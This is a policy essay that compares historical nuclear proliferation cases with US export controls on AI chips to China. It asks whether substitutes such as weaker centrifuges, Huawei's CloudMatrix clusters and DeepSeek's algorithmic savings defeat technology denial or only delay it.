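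Others have questioned how much the help matters. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, thinks the link between civilian nuclear power and proliferation is overstated. A power programme gives a state skills, but it also draws outside attention and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. Gibbons (2020), in *Supply to Deny*, objects that the studies of assistance overshadow how useful it is in strengthening non-proliferation. Montgomery (2013), in the chapter "Stop Helping Me", doubts even the technical benefit and discusses assistance that impedes nuclear programmes. The poor-quality parts Iran first received from Khan may be an example.

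Critics of export controls need Montgomery to be largely right that foreign help adds little to a programme. Denying that help would then take little away. But if foreign help is usually what makes a programme succeed, a state that is refused it and has no other supplier may be unable to follow another technical route.

Statistics may not settle whether substitution defeats denial, because suppliers choose whom to help and governments that want a bomb seek help. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a similar problem with measuring the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ideal experiment would rerun history without the treaty, and the next best would assign membership at random. Researchers can't run either experiment, or the equivalent ones for supplier denial.

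### Whether suppliers control the inputs

Iraq chose EMIS partly because the main equipment was not on any control list, and Pakistan could buy inverters because no multilateral nuclear list covered them. Both gaps later closed, and in the 1990s governments also adopted a stronger inspection protocol, as War on the Rocks recounts. Suppliers have tended to control a route after a state has used it, so the first state to use it has an easier time than those that follow. Past successes therefore exaggerate how open the same routes are now, though they may be a fair guide to untried routes.

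Listed goods can also reach weapons programmes. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* finds that in the known cases of proliferation, states had often diverted material and technology bought abroad for peaceful purposes. It counts all of these as failures of export control. Secondary suppliers such as North Korea, the subject of Ellis's article, make such failures more likely because they have little stake in the rules.

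If a programme depended on controlled inputs that leaked, its success is poor evidence that denial is useless, because better enforcement could have slowed it. This makes the distinction between uncontrolled inputs and those that are merely easy to get important here, even though it makes no difference to the buyer.

### When building more does not help

Enriched uranium accumulates, and a gram from a bad machine is as useful as a gram from a good one. Iran could therefore make up for its weak IR-1 centrifuges by running more of them, but Iraq's separators were too bulky to build in large numbers.

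Some goals cannot be met by using more units of a weaker technology. A heavy satellite needs a single upper stage powerful enough to lift it, and two weaker stages on separate rockets cannot replace it, so India had to develop the engine it had been refused. Iraq's first warhead concept was too heavy for its missiles, and having more missiles would not have changed that.

Soviet submarines are another example. American submariners called them "roaring cows" because they could hear one from a hundred miles away, and building more of them would not have made any of them quieter. The Soviet Union then acquired nine machines that Western export controls were meant to keep from it. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), its submarines became twenty times quieter and the detection range fell to about five miles. The machines cost $17 million, and the US Department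 of Defense estimated that it would need $30 billion to compensate. The machines probably do not account for all of the noise reduction, since Soviet engineers may have been making other improvements at the same time.

The case for substitution is therefore stronger for bomb material than for performance that a single machine must achieve by itself, such as a missile's accuracy. A buyer can sometimes work around poor performance by changing the target, as Iraq did when it fired inaccurate missiles at cities, but that comes close to lowering the goal.

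### Whether the substitute arrives on time

Pakistan's enriched uranium and Iraq's Al-Hussein missile are the substitutes most likely to have arrived no later than the denied item would have. In both cases, engineers were already working on the substitute when the preferred project failed. By contrast, Iraq had done only preliminary work on electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) when it lost the Osirak reactor, so nearly all the set-up time still lay ahead. A buyer that expects a refusal and starts on a substitute early can avoid most of the delay, but it has to pay for two projects at once.

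Koch (2019) argues in *Frustration and Delay* that supply-side controls affect a programme mainly in indirect ways. They may not stop it, but they push it on to slower paths. Iraq fits this description because it ended up with a method that the United States had abandoned decades before.

Slow progress may also be the government's choice. Koch's dissertation includes a timeline of Pakistan's programme in which leaders decided to speed it up in 1975 and 1977, slowed it in 1989 because they thought they had enough to deter an attack, and sped it up again in 2007. France began to stall over Chashma in 1977, though the timeline does not link this to that year's decision. If France's stalling did prompt the decision, it sped up Pakistan's work on uranium while delaying its work on plutonium.

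Koch also found that militarised governments were less likely to accelerate a programme, while states with more independent nuclear agencies were more likely to. Suppliers have little influence over these domestic conditions. The number of years a programme took therefore reflects how hard its leaders pushed as well as how difficult the route was.

The broadest evidence on timing comes from Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*. He compares dedicated nuclear weapons projects that began before and after 1970:

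| Projects begun | Number | Successes | Average time for the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

The difference in success rates is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few cases. If ten of the seventeen projects had succeeded at random, the probability that all seven early ones would be among them is about 0.6 percent. Excluding Iran, whose outcome Hymans considered open, raises the probability to about 1 percent.

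The 17-year average is much less reliable, because it covers only three programmes and the end date of a secret programme depends partly on how completion is defined. Pakistan probably had the material for a weapon by about 1984 but did not hold its own test until 1998. Using one date instead of the other changes the average by almost five years.

Later programmes were slower, even though the spread of technical knowledge during this period should have made them faster. Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to a cause other than denial, although at first glance it suggests that denial works.

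### Harder routes and worse managers

Hymans accepts that treaties and export controls closed off the most direct routes, but he thinks they became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, when governments lengthened the lists and began to enforce them properly. The slowdown had started at least twenty years earlier. He also rejects the idea that it happened because leaders cared less about getting a bomb. In his view, leaders lose interest because the work is going badly, and France's programme did well despite lukewarm political support.

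He himself attributes the difference to management. Scientists on a large project need some professional freedom and must cooperate. The early programmes mostly allowed this, even in Stalin's Soviet Union, where physicists kept surprising autonomy. Later programmes were more often in countries with weak civil services, whose rulers relied on threats and rewards. Money was not the main difference, because China succeeded while very poor and Libya failed despite its oil revenue.

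Hymans's dates count against the 1990s regime as the cause of the slowdown, but the refusals of the 1970s could still have caused it. The formal lists had large gaps before the 1990s, but individual governments were already refusing important sales. Canada stopped supplying Pakistan in 1976, France withdrew from Chashma soon afterwards, and Iraq failed to get the reactor it wanted from either country. Koch's later work dates the start of the most restrictive period for weapons programmes to 1975.

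Iraq is Hymans's main example of bad management. In 1987 Hussein Kamil asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and Kamil gave him 45 days. In the rush that followed, an expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. Hymans concludes that Iraq's scientists were exhausted and divided by 1991, and that the programme "had already crumbled from within".

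Braut-Hegghammer also blames weak institutions for Iraq's troubles, but she thinks the programme had begun to make progress under Kamil and would probably have produced a weapon in the mid-1990s. She believes Iraq's management was improving, while Hymans believes it was getting worse. If Hymans is right, EMIS might never have produced a bomb, and estimates of the delay in years mean little.

Denial and bad management are usually treated as rival explanations, but they can also make each other worse. A harder route has more unsolved problems, needs more teams to cooperate and gives officials more failures to hide. Hymans's averages can illustrate this. Suppose that a harder route and a worse organisation each lengthen a programme by the same proportion, and that together they account for the whole increase from 7 years to 17:

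| | Easier route | Harder route |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run programme | 7 years | 10.9 years |
| Badly run programme | 10.9 years | 17 years |

Supplier refusals and poor management would each add about four years alone, but together they add ten. Roughly two of those years come from the combination, so they can't sensibly be assigned to suppliers or managers alone. The equal split between the two is an assumption, and Hymans would give management a much larger share. Whatever the split, if the effects multiply, the same refusal delays a badly run programme longer than a well-run one, here by about six years instead of four. Kemp reaches a similar view from the other side of the debate.

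Iraq offers a rough test because its EMIS and centrifuge teams worked under the same dictator. The centrifuge team got off to a faster start with German help, which suggests that access to technology mattered a good deal even when the institutions were largely unchanged, though Kamil's reorganisation makes the comparison less reliable.

### Governments that found no substitute

Most examples of substitution come from states that persisted until they got results, which makes substitution look easier than it is. South Korea and Libya are exceptions, for almost opposite reasons.

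South Korea arranged in the mid-1970s to buy a reprocessing plant from France, as Pakistan had. It gave up the purchase in 1976 after American officials indicated that going ahead could jeopardise its nuclear power programme and its alliance with the United States. France had been willing to sell, so the pressure worked by changing South Korea's decision, whereas the pressure over Pakistan's plant at Chashma worked mainly on France.

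South Korea did not then build a secret enrichment plant, as Pakistan did at Kahuta. It may have lacked the means, since no South Korean engineer had brought home centrifuge designs, but such a plant would also have put the same alliance at risk. The four premises leave out this risk because they assume that the buyer still pursues its goal after a refusal. A supplier does not need to block every route if it can threaten something the buyer values more than the bomb.

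Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the successes of sanctions tend to be invisible. Governments that depend on the United States expect sanctions and never start a weapons programme. Those that start anyway mostly have little to lose, so sanctions against them usually fail. Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed therefore makes sanctions look ineffective. Studies of states that found substitutes have the same bias, because they leave out governments that expected to be refused technology and gave up their plans early.

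Levite writes in *Never Say Never Again* that people in the 1960s predicted dozens of nuclear states, but many governments reversed course, held back, or settled for being able to build a bomb later. He credits this mainly to the political climate that the United States created. His account suggests that restraint had many causes and that supplier denial does not explain every country without a bomb.

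American pressure has a mixed record. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* compares South Korea with Pakistan, Iran in the 1970s and West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil, and finds that optimism about America's ability to dissuade other countries is misplaced. Petrovics (2021) points out in *The Right Tool* that judging such policies only by whether they succeed overlooks the chance that they provoke a dangerous reaction. On that view, driving a buyer into a secret programme is worse than merely failing to dissuade it.

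Libya could buy a great deal, but Braut-Hegghammer describes three decades of purchases that brought it hardly any closer to a weapon. Its scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without result. Staff often missed work, and the government had too few to dismiss them easily. Some of the Egyptian scientists it hired went on strike during a conflict between the two countries in 1977. Technicians left some equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it, and sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet research reactor.

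The Khan network did not solve these problems. Hymans cites a 2005 US government report that found Libya had bought all the items Khan offered but could not "put them together and make them work". This was partly because Muammar Gaddafi had weakened his own state. According to the Stanton Foundation's *Alliances and Weapons Selections* (2022), he dismantled much of the bureaucracy because he feared that elite rivals would overthrow him, and the state that remained struggled to monitor a large nuclear programme.

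Libya is therefore weak evidence that export controls work, because it largely evaded them. But it also weakens the case against controls, because having a technical route and the inputs was not nearly enough for Libya to succeed. Hiring foreign experts can fail as well. After the Second World War, Argentina's president Juan Perón recruited scientists from the defeated Nazi regime and put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of his nuclear programme. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, and he realised his mistake when people abroad ridiculed the claim.

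Case selection also explains some of the disagreement over missiles. Pollack (2011) looks at nonproliferation policies as a group and finds that export-control diplomacy reduced the supply of missiles, while pressure on importers reduced demand. Salisbury looks at North Korea, which made huge progress under one of the most extensive sanctions regimes in history. Both findings can be true, because controls can discourage most buyers and still fail against the most determined one.

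### What delay is worth

A programme that reaches its goal five years late may look like a failure for the suppliers, but a lot can happen in five years. If each year brings some chance p of an event that ends the programme, such as a war, a new government or a settlement, the chance that one occurs during a delay of d years is:

1 − (1 − p)^d

If the chance of such an event is 5 percent a year, it is 14 percent over a three-year delay and 40 percent over a ten-year delay. Nobody knows the real annual chance for any country, but the formula shows why a delay can be worthwhile even when the suppliers can't predict what will happen during it.

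In Iraq, the standard example, the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme about four years before it would probably have had enough uranium. Braut-Hegghammer points out that a nuclear-armed Saddam might have made the 2003 invasion impossible, so those few years may have changed the region's history.

It is uncertain how much credit the suppliers deserve for this. Even Iraq's fastest plan for EMIS would have produced the first 15 kilograms only in August 1991, seven months after the bombing began. If France had rebuilt Osirak and Iraq had waited until 1990 to misuse it, the plutonium would also have come too late, or nearly so. The refusals made the difference only if Iraq could have finished much earlier with cooperative suppliers, for example by diverting plutonium in the early 1980s despite the inspectors. The war had nothing to do with export controls. Saddam brought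 it on by invading Kuwait, and he might have invaded later.

Argentina's Condor II project also ran late, and in the meantime the country got a new president who cared more about American credit than about the missile. Events during a delay can also favour the buyer. Pakistan was still working towards its first bomb in December 1979, when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Washington more tolerant. If Pakistan had been ready to test a bomb a year earlier, the American government would have been much less forgiving.

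Export controls can also give suppliers some of the years that persuasion and security guarantees take. Kemp recommends that governments address the reasons states want weapons, and Jenkins supports shifting policy in that direction, though both present this as an alternative to relying so heavily on controls.

### Substitutes that nobody is looking for

A substitute that takes longer gives outsiders more time to discover it. But it may also be harder to notice in any given year. Suppose the preferred route takes eight years and has a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, while the substitute takes twelve years with a 5 percent chance:

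| | Years needed | Yearly chance of discovery | Chance of discovery before completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred route | 8 | 10 percent | 57 percent |
| Substitute | 12 | 5 percent | 46 percent |

The refusal has delayed the programme by four years and made it more likely to finish undetected. With these figures, refusal has this second effect if the substitute's yearly chance of discovery is below about 7 percent. Whether the delay is worth the lower chance of detection depends on what outsiders would have done with an early warning.

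Hardly anyone abroad was looking for Iraq's EMIS programme, and it went unrecognised for about ten years. Reactors bought openly from abroad come with inspectors and foreign engineers, and Miller's work on nuclear energy suggests that a civilian programme makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect. Refusing to supply reactors can remove these observers, which is part of Gibbons's case for supplying technology under conditions.

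Purchases also reveal a programme, because a state that keeps trying to buy controlled goods leaves a record of orders and refusals that governments can compare. Hymans writes that Kamil's hunt for sensitive materials in the late 1980s was so blatant that even inattentive officials began to notice, whereas the EMIS team, which bought mostly unlisted goods, had attracted little attention. When a buyer switches to unlisted goods, suppliers lose a source of warning as well as a means of control.

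Hymans also gives a reason not to assume that work outsiders have missed is advanced. He argues that Iran often hid weapons-related work because it was at an early stage or going badly. He considers it unreasonable to suppose that a state struggling with its known centrifuges has better ones in a secret plant. Iraq did hide large separators, but they were working at about 5 percent of their design output when the war stopped them.

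## Older chips and algorithmic workarounds

AI developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips, and they need chips again to run the model for users. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the chips Chinese developers can buy for either purpose. Chinese companies have responded with versions of all three forms of substitution: grouping weaker chips in larger clusters, pushing older manufacturing equipment further, and using algorithms that need less computation.

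### What Washington denies and Beijing declines

American export controls cover leading AI chips, the tools for making them, and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside the processor). Nvidia, the American company whose chips most developers prefer, is not allowed to sell its Blackwell and Rubin generations in China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

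The rules for the H200, a chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, changed during 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it. In January the Commerce Department dropped its presumption of denial for such chips and began judging each application separately. Nvidia could ship China at most half the quantity it shipped to American customers, and the chips faced a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the United States.

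In July 2026 a US official called H200 sales to China "minimal", but they later grew. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China.

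The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. A day earlier, the American government had issued a rule against selling advanced chips to data centres abroad that let Chinese companies use them remotely.

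Beijing also restricted H200 imports because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*, says China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped selling them. When a Chinese company uses a domestic chip because Beijing blocked the H200, it is substituting for technology denied by a supplier only in relation to the Blackwell and Rubin chips, which it could not buy at all.

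### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

The best-documented hardware substitute is the CloudMatrix 384, a system from the Chinese company Huawei that links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares it with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's Blackwell system of the same period:

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
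|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 times |
| Computation per chip (trillion operations a second) | 2,500 | 780 | 0.3 times |
| Total computation (thousand trillion operations a second) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 times |
| High-bandwidth memory | 13.8 terabytes | 49.2 terabytes | 3.6 times |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 times |

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by using more of them, as Iran did with weak centrifuges, and its system has more total computing power than Nvidia's. However, it uses about 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's to do the same work. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives a slightly higher figure of 2.5 times.

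The extra electricity is a minor expense for a machine with 384 AI processors. Nvidia's equipment would need about 242 kW to match Huawei's total computation, so Huawei's system uses an extra 317 kW, or about 2,800 megawatt-hours over a year of continuous running. At the price Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions in 2025, $56 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $156,000 a year, before any extra cooling.

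The network is a bigger burden. Chips that share a model have to exchange data constantly, whereas centrifuges only pass gas to their neighbours, and Huawei needed 6,912 optical transceivers and 16 racks to connect all its chips. In 2022 Nvidia announced a comparable design with 256 chips, then dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable. Huawei adopted an approach that the leading producer had rejected, much as Iraq did with electromagnetic separation, though Huawei's version appears to work far better than Iraq's did.

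The evidence for that comes mostly from Huawei. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system. Each chip produced 1,943 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with an average of 1,850 for DeepSeek's own service on Nvidia H800 chips. But the H800 is a Hopper chip, older than Blackwell, and a controlled test has advantages over a service that handles real customers. The test also covered only running a model, so it does not show that the system trains one equally well.

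Switching chips also takes set-up time, because programmers have written most AI software for Nvidia's. Zuo and colleagues say developers can move to Huawei's chips with minimal code changes. But *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of the same chip family, describes the Huawei version of a popular program for running models as a separate codebase that rewrites much of the original and supports only some of its features.

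### What limits the number of chips

A buyer can make up for weak chips only if it can get enough of them. Patel and colleagues judged in April 2025 that China was short of silicon and memory but had plenty of electricity, because since 2011 it had added as much generating capacity as the whole American grid has.

Memory limited Huawei much more than electricity did. The company had stockpiled an estimated 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. Those chips would have filled about 4,200 CloudMatrix systems, with as much computation as 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The systems would have drawn about 2.3 gigawatts, which China's grid could have supplied without much trouble. Replacing the memory would have been much harder, because it came mainly from Samsung, a Korean company, and American rules now covered new supplies. China's own memory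 maker was still a year from producing in volume.

High-bandwidth memory is scarce, and by the figures in the table, Huawei's system also uses 2.1 times as much of it per unit of computation as Nvidia's. Some of the extra memory is useful, since large models need a lot of it, and Huawei uses an older type that may be easier to obtain. Even so, a tight limit on memory hurts a maker of many weak chips more than a maker of a few strong ones.

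Manufacturing is the other bottleneck. Patel and colleagues found that most Ascend chips contained silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which Huawei had obtained by evading sanctions. They estimated that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million pieces, enough for about 800,000 of the earlier 910B chips and 1.05 million of the 910C. A cluster of 910C chips is still a substitute for Blackwell, but it does not show that China can produce the substitute alone until Chinese factories can make the silicon in quantity.

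The Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make chips of the same generation with older equipment by repeating steps that the newest machines, which it cannot buy, do once. Each extra step takes time and can introduce defects, so a smaller share of the chips on each silicon wafer works. If that share, called the yield, falls from 80 percent to 40, the factory needs twice as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips.

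In 2025, SMIC was about to reach a capacity of nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month. Patel and colleagues thought it could make very large numbers of Ascend chips if its yield improved and it kept getting foreign tools, maintenance and chemicals. They saw this as a reason to tighten controls on those supplies. Their figures are more than a year old, and Chinese memory and yields may have improved since. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei expected its next chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, by the end of 2026.

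### DeepSeek's savings

DeepSeek became the standard example of the algorithmic workaround with its V3 model of December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. V3 also compresses its stored record of the text so far by up to 93 percent and does much of its arithmetic with less precise numbers.

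DeepSeek ran V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had made for China to comply with the 2022 rules. The H800 is a variant of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. V3 shows what a skilled team could do with a legal, slightly weakened version of a leading chip. It is weaker evidence of what the same team could do with only Chinese chips.

In April 2026 DeepSeek released previews of two V4 models. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), focuses on very long texts, which require a lot of computation from ordinary models because they compare every token with every earlier one. For a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model, and its stored record of earlier tokens is 10 percent as large. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10 percent and 7 percent.

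It is unclear exactly which chips DeepSeek used to train its V4 models. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) presents the release as a shift away from American hardware, but the technical detail it cites is only that DeepSeek had checked one method of spreading work across chips on both Nvidia and Huawei processors. Huawei says its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash. DeepSeek did not say whether it also used Nvidia's, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which draws on Reuters. Quartz (2026) adds that it is not known how the training was split between the two companies' chips.

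Running V4 on Huawei chips is better established than training it on them. Huawei adapted its whole Ascend line to run V4, but the South China Morning Post notes that leading Chinese models still rely on American chips for training. 4o4-ai, a site that summarises other outlets' reports, says DeepSeek once tried training on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's after problems with chip quality, connection speed and software. This second-hand account is consistent with the other evidence. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that by July 2026 another team had used a Huawei system for post-training, the later stage that refines a model, on the V4 family. Chinese developers seem to be moving the easier stages to Chinese chips first.

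### Workarounds and general progress

DeepSeek's savings have two sources that people often conflate. One is a set of methods that partly make up for restricted hardware and are useful mainly to developers who have to work with it. V3 limited how many machines could process each token, which reduced traffic over slow links, and V4 removed the limit. Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek's model to a different 8-bit number format because the Ascend 910 does not directly support the one DeepSeek had used.

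Most of the well-known methods can help any AI developer. Meta, Databricks and Alibaba have all used mixtures of experts. DeepSeek trained V4 with an optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters) that other researchers had published, and it published its own models and a description of its methods. An American company can adopt any of these methods and run them on better chips.

Suppose a leader has 100 units of computation and a restricted rival has 25. If a published method doubles what each unit can do, the rival has the equivalent of 50 and the leader has 200. The rival is now closer to what the leader could do a year earlier, but the leader still has four times as much computation.

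Some methods may even favour the leader. DeepSeek stores part of its V4 model in a 4-bit format, which does not raise peak speed on existing chips. The company says future hardware could in theory run calculations that use this format a third more efficiently. If so, part of the benefit will go to whoever can buy the new chips.

The exchange of methods is also uneven, because the leading American companies publish much less about their models than DeepSeek does. A restricted developer's rivals can read its reports, but it may have to rediscover what they already know. It can learn something, though, by studying their models' answers.

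### Estimating the lag

A short formula gives the delay that a shortage of computation causes. Suppose the restricted developer has 1/k of the leader's computation and both know the same methods. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of computation yields, grows g-fold a year. After t years the restricted developer's computation is worth g^t times as much as before, so it catches up with the leader's starting position when g^t = k. That gives:

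lag in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

With a quarter of the computation, the lag is about 1.3 years if efficiency triples each year and 0.8 years if it grows sixfold.

Nobody knows precisely how fast better methods reduce the computation needed for a fixed capability, the rate called g here. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To separate better methods from more computation, it compares models within three Meta families. The training method stayed the same within each family, so the differences in capability showed the effect of extra computation alone. The paper attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. Its central estimate is that the computation needed falls sixfold a year, but the three families gave estimates of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs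 from 1 to 50.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a different approach. They removed individual innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed, and extrapolated to larger ones. They could account for growth of about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. The choice of estimate changes the answer a great deal:

| Yearly growth in efficiency (g) | Half the computation | A quarter | A tenth |
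|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | never catches up | never catches up | never catches up |
| 2.1 | 0.9 years | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 3 | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 | 0.2 years | 0.4 years | 0.6 years |

Gundlach and colleagues also question the formula's assumption that efficiency grows equally fast for everyone. In their experiments the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolate that all the innovations together multiplied efficiency by about 3,360 at the scale typical of notable models in 2023 and by perhaps 20 at a very small scale. Developers with more computation therefore gained more from the same ideas.

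This probably matters less for Chinese companies than the comparison suggests, because its two scales differ by a factor of more than a million, while the restricted developer in the example has a quarter of the leader's computation. If the gain changes smoothly between the two scales, this developer would have seen growth of about 2.0-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold, which adds a month or two to its lag. The difference would be far larger for a university laboratory. Gundlach and colleagues also note that some innovations look unimpressive in small experiments, so a developer that cannot run large ones may never find them. This second problem may be more serious for a large company.

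The formula also holds the restricted developer's computation fixed, although most companies keep buying chips. If its computation grows h-fold a year as well, the lag becomes:

lag in years = ln(k) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(h))

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. A developer whose computation grew at that pace but was always a quarter of the leader's would be only five to seven months behind if g is between 3 and 6. Export controls can therefore lengthen the lag by slowing the growth of a rival's computation, even if they take away none of its existing chips.

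### Measured lags

Published measurements of the actual gap are close to those figures. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. DeepSeek estimates from tests of reasoning that V4-Pro trails the leading models by about three to six months.

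The agreement doesn't show what the controls achieved, because different shortfalls in computation can produce the same lag. A developer with a bit over half of the leader's computation would be six months behind if g is 3 and the developer buys no more chips. A developer with a fifth of the leader's computation would also be six months behind if g is 6 and its stock of chips grows at the usual pace.

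While they trained these models, Chinese developers also had stockpiles and could legally buy H800s at first and H200s later, so they were not limited to substitutes. Others may have used the denied chips themselves. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. UA.News reports that Chinese laboratories had gained access to such chips outside China. If V4 or its rivals depended on smuggled or remotely used Blackwells, their scores are weak evidence of how well older chips and clever algorithms can replace the denied chips.

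A follower can also narrow the gap by copying the outputs of a stronger model, which gives it training material that the leader paid to develop. Release policies can distort measurements of the gap, because a company that tests its best model privately for months looks less advanced than it is, while one that releases early looks closer to the front.

We also cannot observe how large the gap would be if Chinese companies could buy freely. They might have caught up, or a shortage of money or experienced staff might have kept them behind anyway.

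### Slowing China or speeding it up

People who think the controls are working can cite statements by Chinese companies. When DeepSeek released V4, it warned that it would have trouble serving enough users until the second half of the year, when it expected more Huawei hardware. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on data centres abroad "sets everyone back in China". Executives have reasons to complain about rules that cost them money, but it is hard to see why Tencent would object if domestic chips were an adequate replacement.

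Opponents of the controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that American companies should stay in China. He said in April that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had an obvious commercial interest, but his fear is plausible: every customer that moves to Huawei helps fund its next chip and find the faults in its software.

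After the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing held most of the chips back, which complicates both positions. If American controls alone were driving self-reliance, Chinese companies should have rushed to buy, and their government should have let them. Beijing's decision suggests that selling more would not have ended the push for domestic chips, at least by 2026. Supporters of Huang's view can reply that the damage dates from 2022, because a government that has lost access to a supplier once will not want to depend on it again.

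Export controls can leave Chinese developers short of computation for several years while giving Chinese suppliers the orders they need to improve, so supporters and critics of the controls may both be right, over different periods. Whether the controls benefit the United States overall depends on how much the next few years matter compared with the decade after, and on whether China would have built the same industry anyway. There is a similar doubt about Pakistan's centrifuge project, which started before the refusal that supposedly caused it.

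### A target that moves

Training computation accumulates much as enriched uranium does. A calculation done on a weak chip counts as much as one done on a strong chip if the network is fast enough, so a developer can save time by using more money and electricity until some scarce input runs out.

The comparison weakens once the threshold has been reached. A state that wants a first weapon needs a certain quantity of material, no matter how much its rivals have, which is why Kemp can argue that the centrifuge of the 1960s is still good enough. An AI company's customers, by contrast, no longer care whether it can match the best model of two years ago.

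Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods alone would add about 0.3. A developer whose computation stopped growing would therefore advance at roughly half the speed of the leaders. It would still reach every fixed milestone eventually, but it would fall almost half a year further behind for each year the restriction lasted.

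A bomb programme can also stop enriching uranium once it has enough, but a trained model needs chips whenever it runs, and each additional user or task takes more computation. V4-Pro gets its best results partly by generating long chains of reasoning before it answers, which increases the computation needed for each answer. A developer with a quarter of the leader's chips might match its test scores within months and still be able to run only a quarter as many copies. Lags measured by test scores don't reflect this difference in capacity, because a test needs only one copy.

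However, some of the goals that worry governments are fixed. A model either can or cannot carry out a particular cyberattack, and an attacker may need to run it only a few times. The nuclear comparison fits such dangers fairly well, because as the computation needed falls, restricted developers can reach the capability too, and chip controls can only delay this.
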